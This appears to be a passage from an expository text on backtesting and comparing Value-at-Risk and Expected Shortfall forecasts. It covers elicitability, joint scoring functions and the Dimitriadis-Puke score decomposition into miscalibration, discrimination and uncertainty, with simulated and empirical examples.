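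ES can be backtested even though, as Gneiting proved in 2011, it is not elicitable. His proof led to the belief that ES could not be backtested, which Acerbi and Szekely rejected in 2014. According to Fissler and colleagues, Acerbi, Szekely and the mathematician Mark Davis pointed out that elicitability has no bearing on whether a model can be checked. A test of correctness needs a statistic whose distribution is known, at least approximately, if the forecasts are right, but it does not need a penalty that correct forecasts minimise. The Basel test of VaR, for example, counts hits and uses no score, even though VaR is elicitable.

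Fissler and colleagues accepted the point in 2015 but questioned whether checking models for correctness was the right task. Passing a test does not prove that a model is correct, and a model that fails may still be better than the standardised approach that would replace it. Correctness is also relative to the information a model uses, so the uninformed forecaster will pass even when a better-informed standard model is available. They concluded that supervisors should compare models, which requires a strictly consistent score.

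ES is not elicitable on its own, but VaR and ES are jointly elicitable, so a scoring function can compare forecasts of the pair. Acerbi and Szekely proposed a joint score in 2014 for losses whose ES is less than a fixed multiple W of their VaR. Fissler and colleagues noted that it lacked a formal proof of strict consistency, and Nolde and Ziegel objected that nobody can say in practice how large W has to be. The family of scoring functions with G and H does not need this restriction.

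Nolde and Ziegel also argued in 2017 that if many models pass a calibration test, a bank can choose the one that requires the least capital and has no reason to look for the most accurate one. They proposed running a calibration test first and then comparing the bank's model with a standard model. They suggested filtered historical simulation with a GARCH model and skewed t shocks as the standard model. The Basel standardised approach cannot fill this role because it produces capital requirements but no forecasts of VaR or ES.

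By then the two sides agreed that a supervisor can check ES forecasts without a scoring function but needs one to rank them. They had not settled what supervision is for. The case for comparing forecasts is strong in principle because, as the uninformed forecaster shows, calibration tests alone can accept a model far worse than the alternatives. It is weaker in practice because, with one year of data, a Diebold–Mariano test may reward a bank for low forecasts, which is the behaviour a supervisor most wants to prevent.

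### Splitting a score into three parts

An average score can show which of two forecasters did better, but not why. Dimitriadis and Puke split it into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For VaR, the calculation needs the average check losses of three series of forecasts:

1. The original forecasts.
2. Recalibrated forecasts, which come from a quantile regression of the losses on a constant and the original forecast.
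3. A constant forecast equal to the α-quantile of all the losses.

*Miscalibration* is how much recalibration lowers the average score. *Discrimination* is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, so it measures how well the forecasts separate risky days from quiet ones. *Uncertainty* is the score of the constant forecast, which is the same for all forecasters.

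In the example with the changing mean μ, the scaled expected check losses split as follows. The added forecaster knows μ but mistakenly reports her 95% VaR, so she has hits on 5% of days instead of 2.5%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows μ | 0 | 0.968 | 3.306 | 2.338 |
| Knows μ, reports the 95% VaR | 0.143 | 0.968 | 3.306 | 2.481 |
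| Does not know μ | 0 | 0 | 3.306 | 3.306 |

With enough data, a hit count will reject the forecaster who reports the wrong level and accept the one who doesn't know μ, even though the first one's forecasts are much better. Adding 0.315 to each of her forecasts corrects them, but adding a constant to the other's forecasts can't supply the missing information about μ.

Dimitriadis and Puke found the same pattern in their 99% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures. The HAR model in the table predicts volatility from intraday price movements, which the other two methods do not use. The p-values come from a regression test of whether the forecasts need recalibration.

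| Method | p-value | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 | 4.018 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 | 4.089 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 | 5.114 |

Historical simulation has the least miscalibration and is the only method that passes the regression test. It scores poorly because it barely distinguishes risky days from quiet ones. HAR has the best score but the most miscalibration, with hits on 2.3% of days. HAR and GARCH both score significantly better than historical simulation at the 1% level, but the difference between HAR and GARCH is not significant.

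Forecasts can have a high discrimination value and still be unusable as they stand. The regression can reverse their direction, so a forecaster who predicts high risk before quiet days and low risk before dangerous ones can get full credit for discrimination, with her error counted only as miscalibration.

### Testing the parts

Meteorologists have used such decompositions for decades, but they lacked a formal way to compare the parts across forecasters. Dimitriadis and Puke provide tests for whether two forecasters have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. Linear recalibration can reproduce both the original forecasts and the constant one, and the regression minimises the same score that the decomposition uses, so neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative in a sample.

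If the true values are positive, the estimated parts are approximately normal in long records, and the test resembles a Diebold–Mariano test. The normal approximation fails when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because estimated miscalibration cannot fall below its true value of zero. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore calculate one p-value for the case in which both values are equal and positive, and one for each forecaster, for the case in which its miscalibration is zero. They report the larger of the first p-value and twice the smaller of the other two, capped at one. This protects against false alarms but reduces power somewhat.

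They checked the tests in simulations with 500 observations, 5,000 repetitions and a nominal size of 10%. The outcome depended on up to four predictors. Each of the two forecasters had one predictor of her own and two that they shared, so miscalibration and discrimination could be varied separately. For forecasts of the mean, the tests rejected true null hypotheses in at most about 10% of cases, and often less. For the 1% quantile, the most extreme one considered, the discrimination test rejected too often in one setting, but this excess shrank as the number of observations grew.

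When two forecasters differed in only one part, the test for that part detected the difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, because noise from the other part did not affect it. For quantiles, power fell towards the extremes, but the discrimination test's advantage over the Diebold–Mariano test grew.

Testing miscalibration and discrimination separately can detect a difference that a test of overall scores misses. Dimitriadis and Puke compared one-year US inflation forecasts by professional economists and consumers over 154 quarters, from 1982 to 2020. The Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference in squared error (p = 0.284). Miscalibration did not differ significantly either, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037). The consumers' discrimination was not significantly different from zero.

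These tests do not yet cover ES. Recalibrating an ES forecast requires a regression for VaR as well, and Dimitriadis and Puke note that errors in that regression would carry over into the estimated parts of the score.
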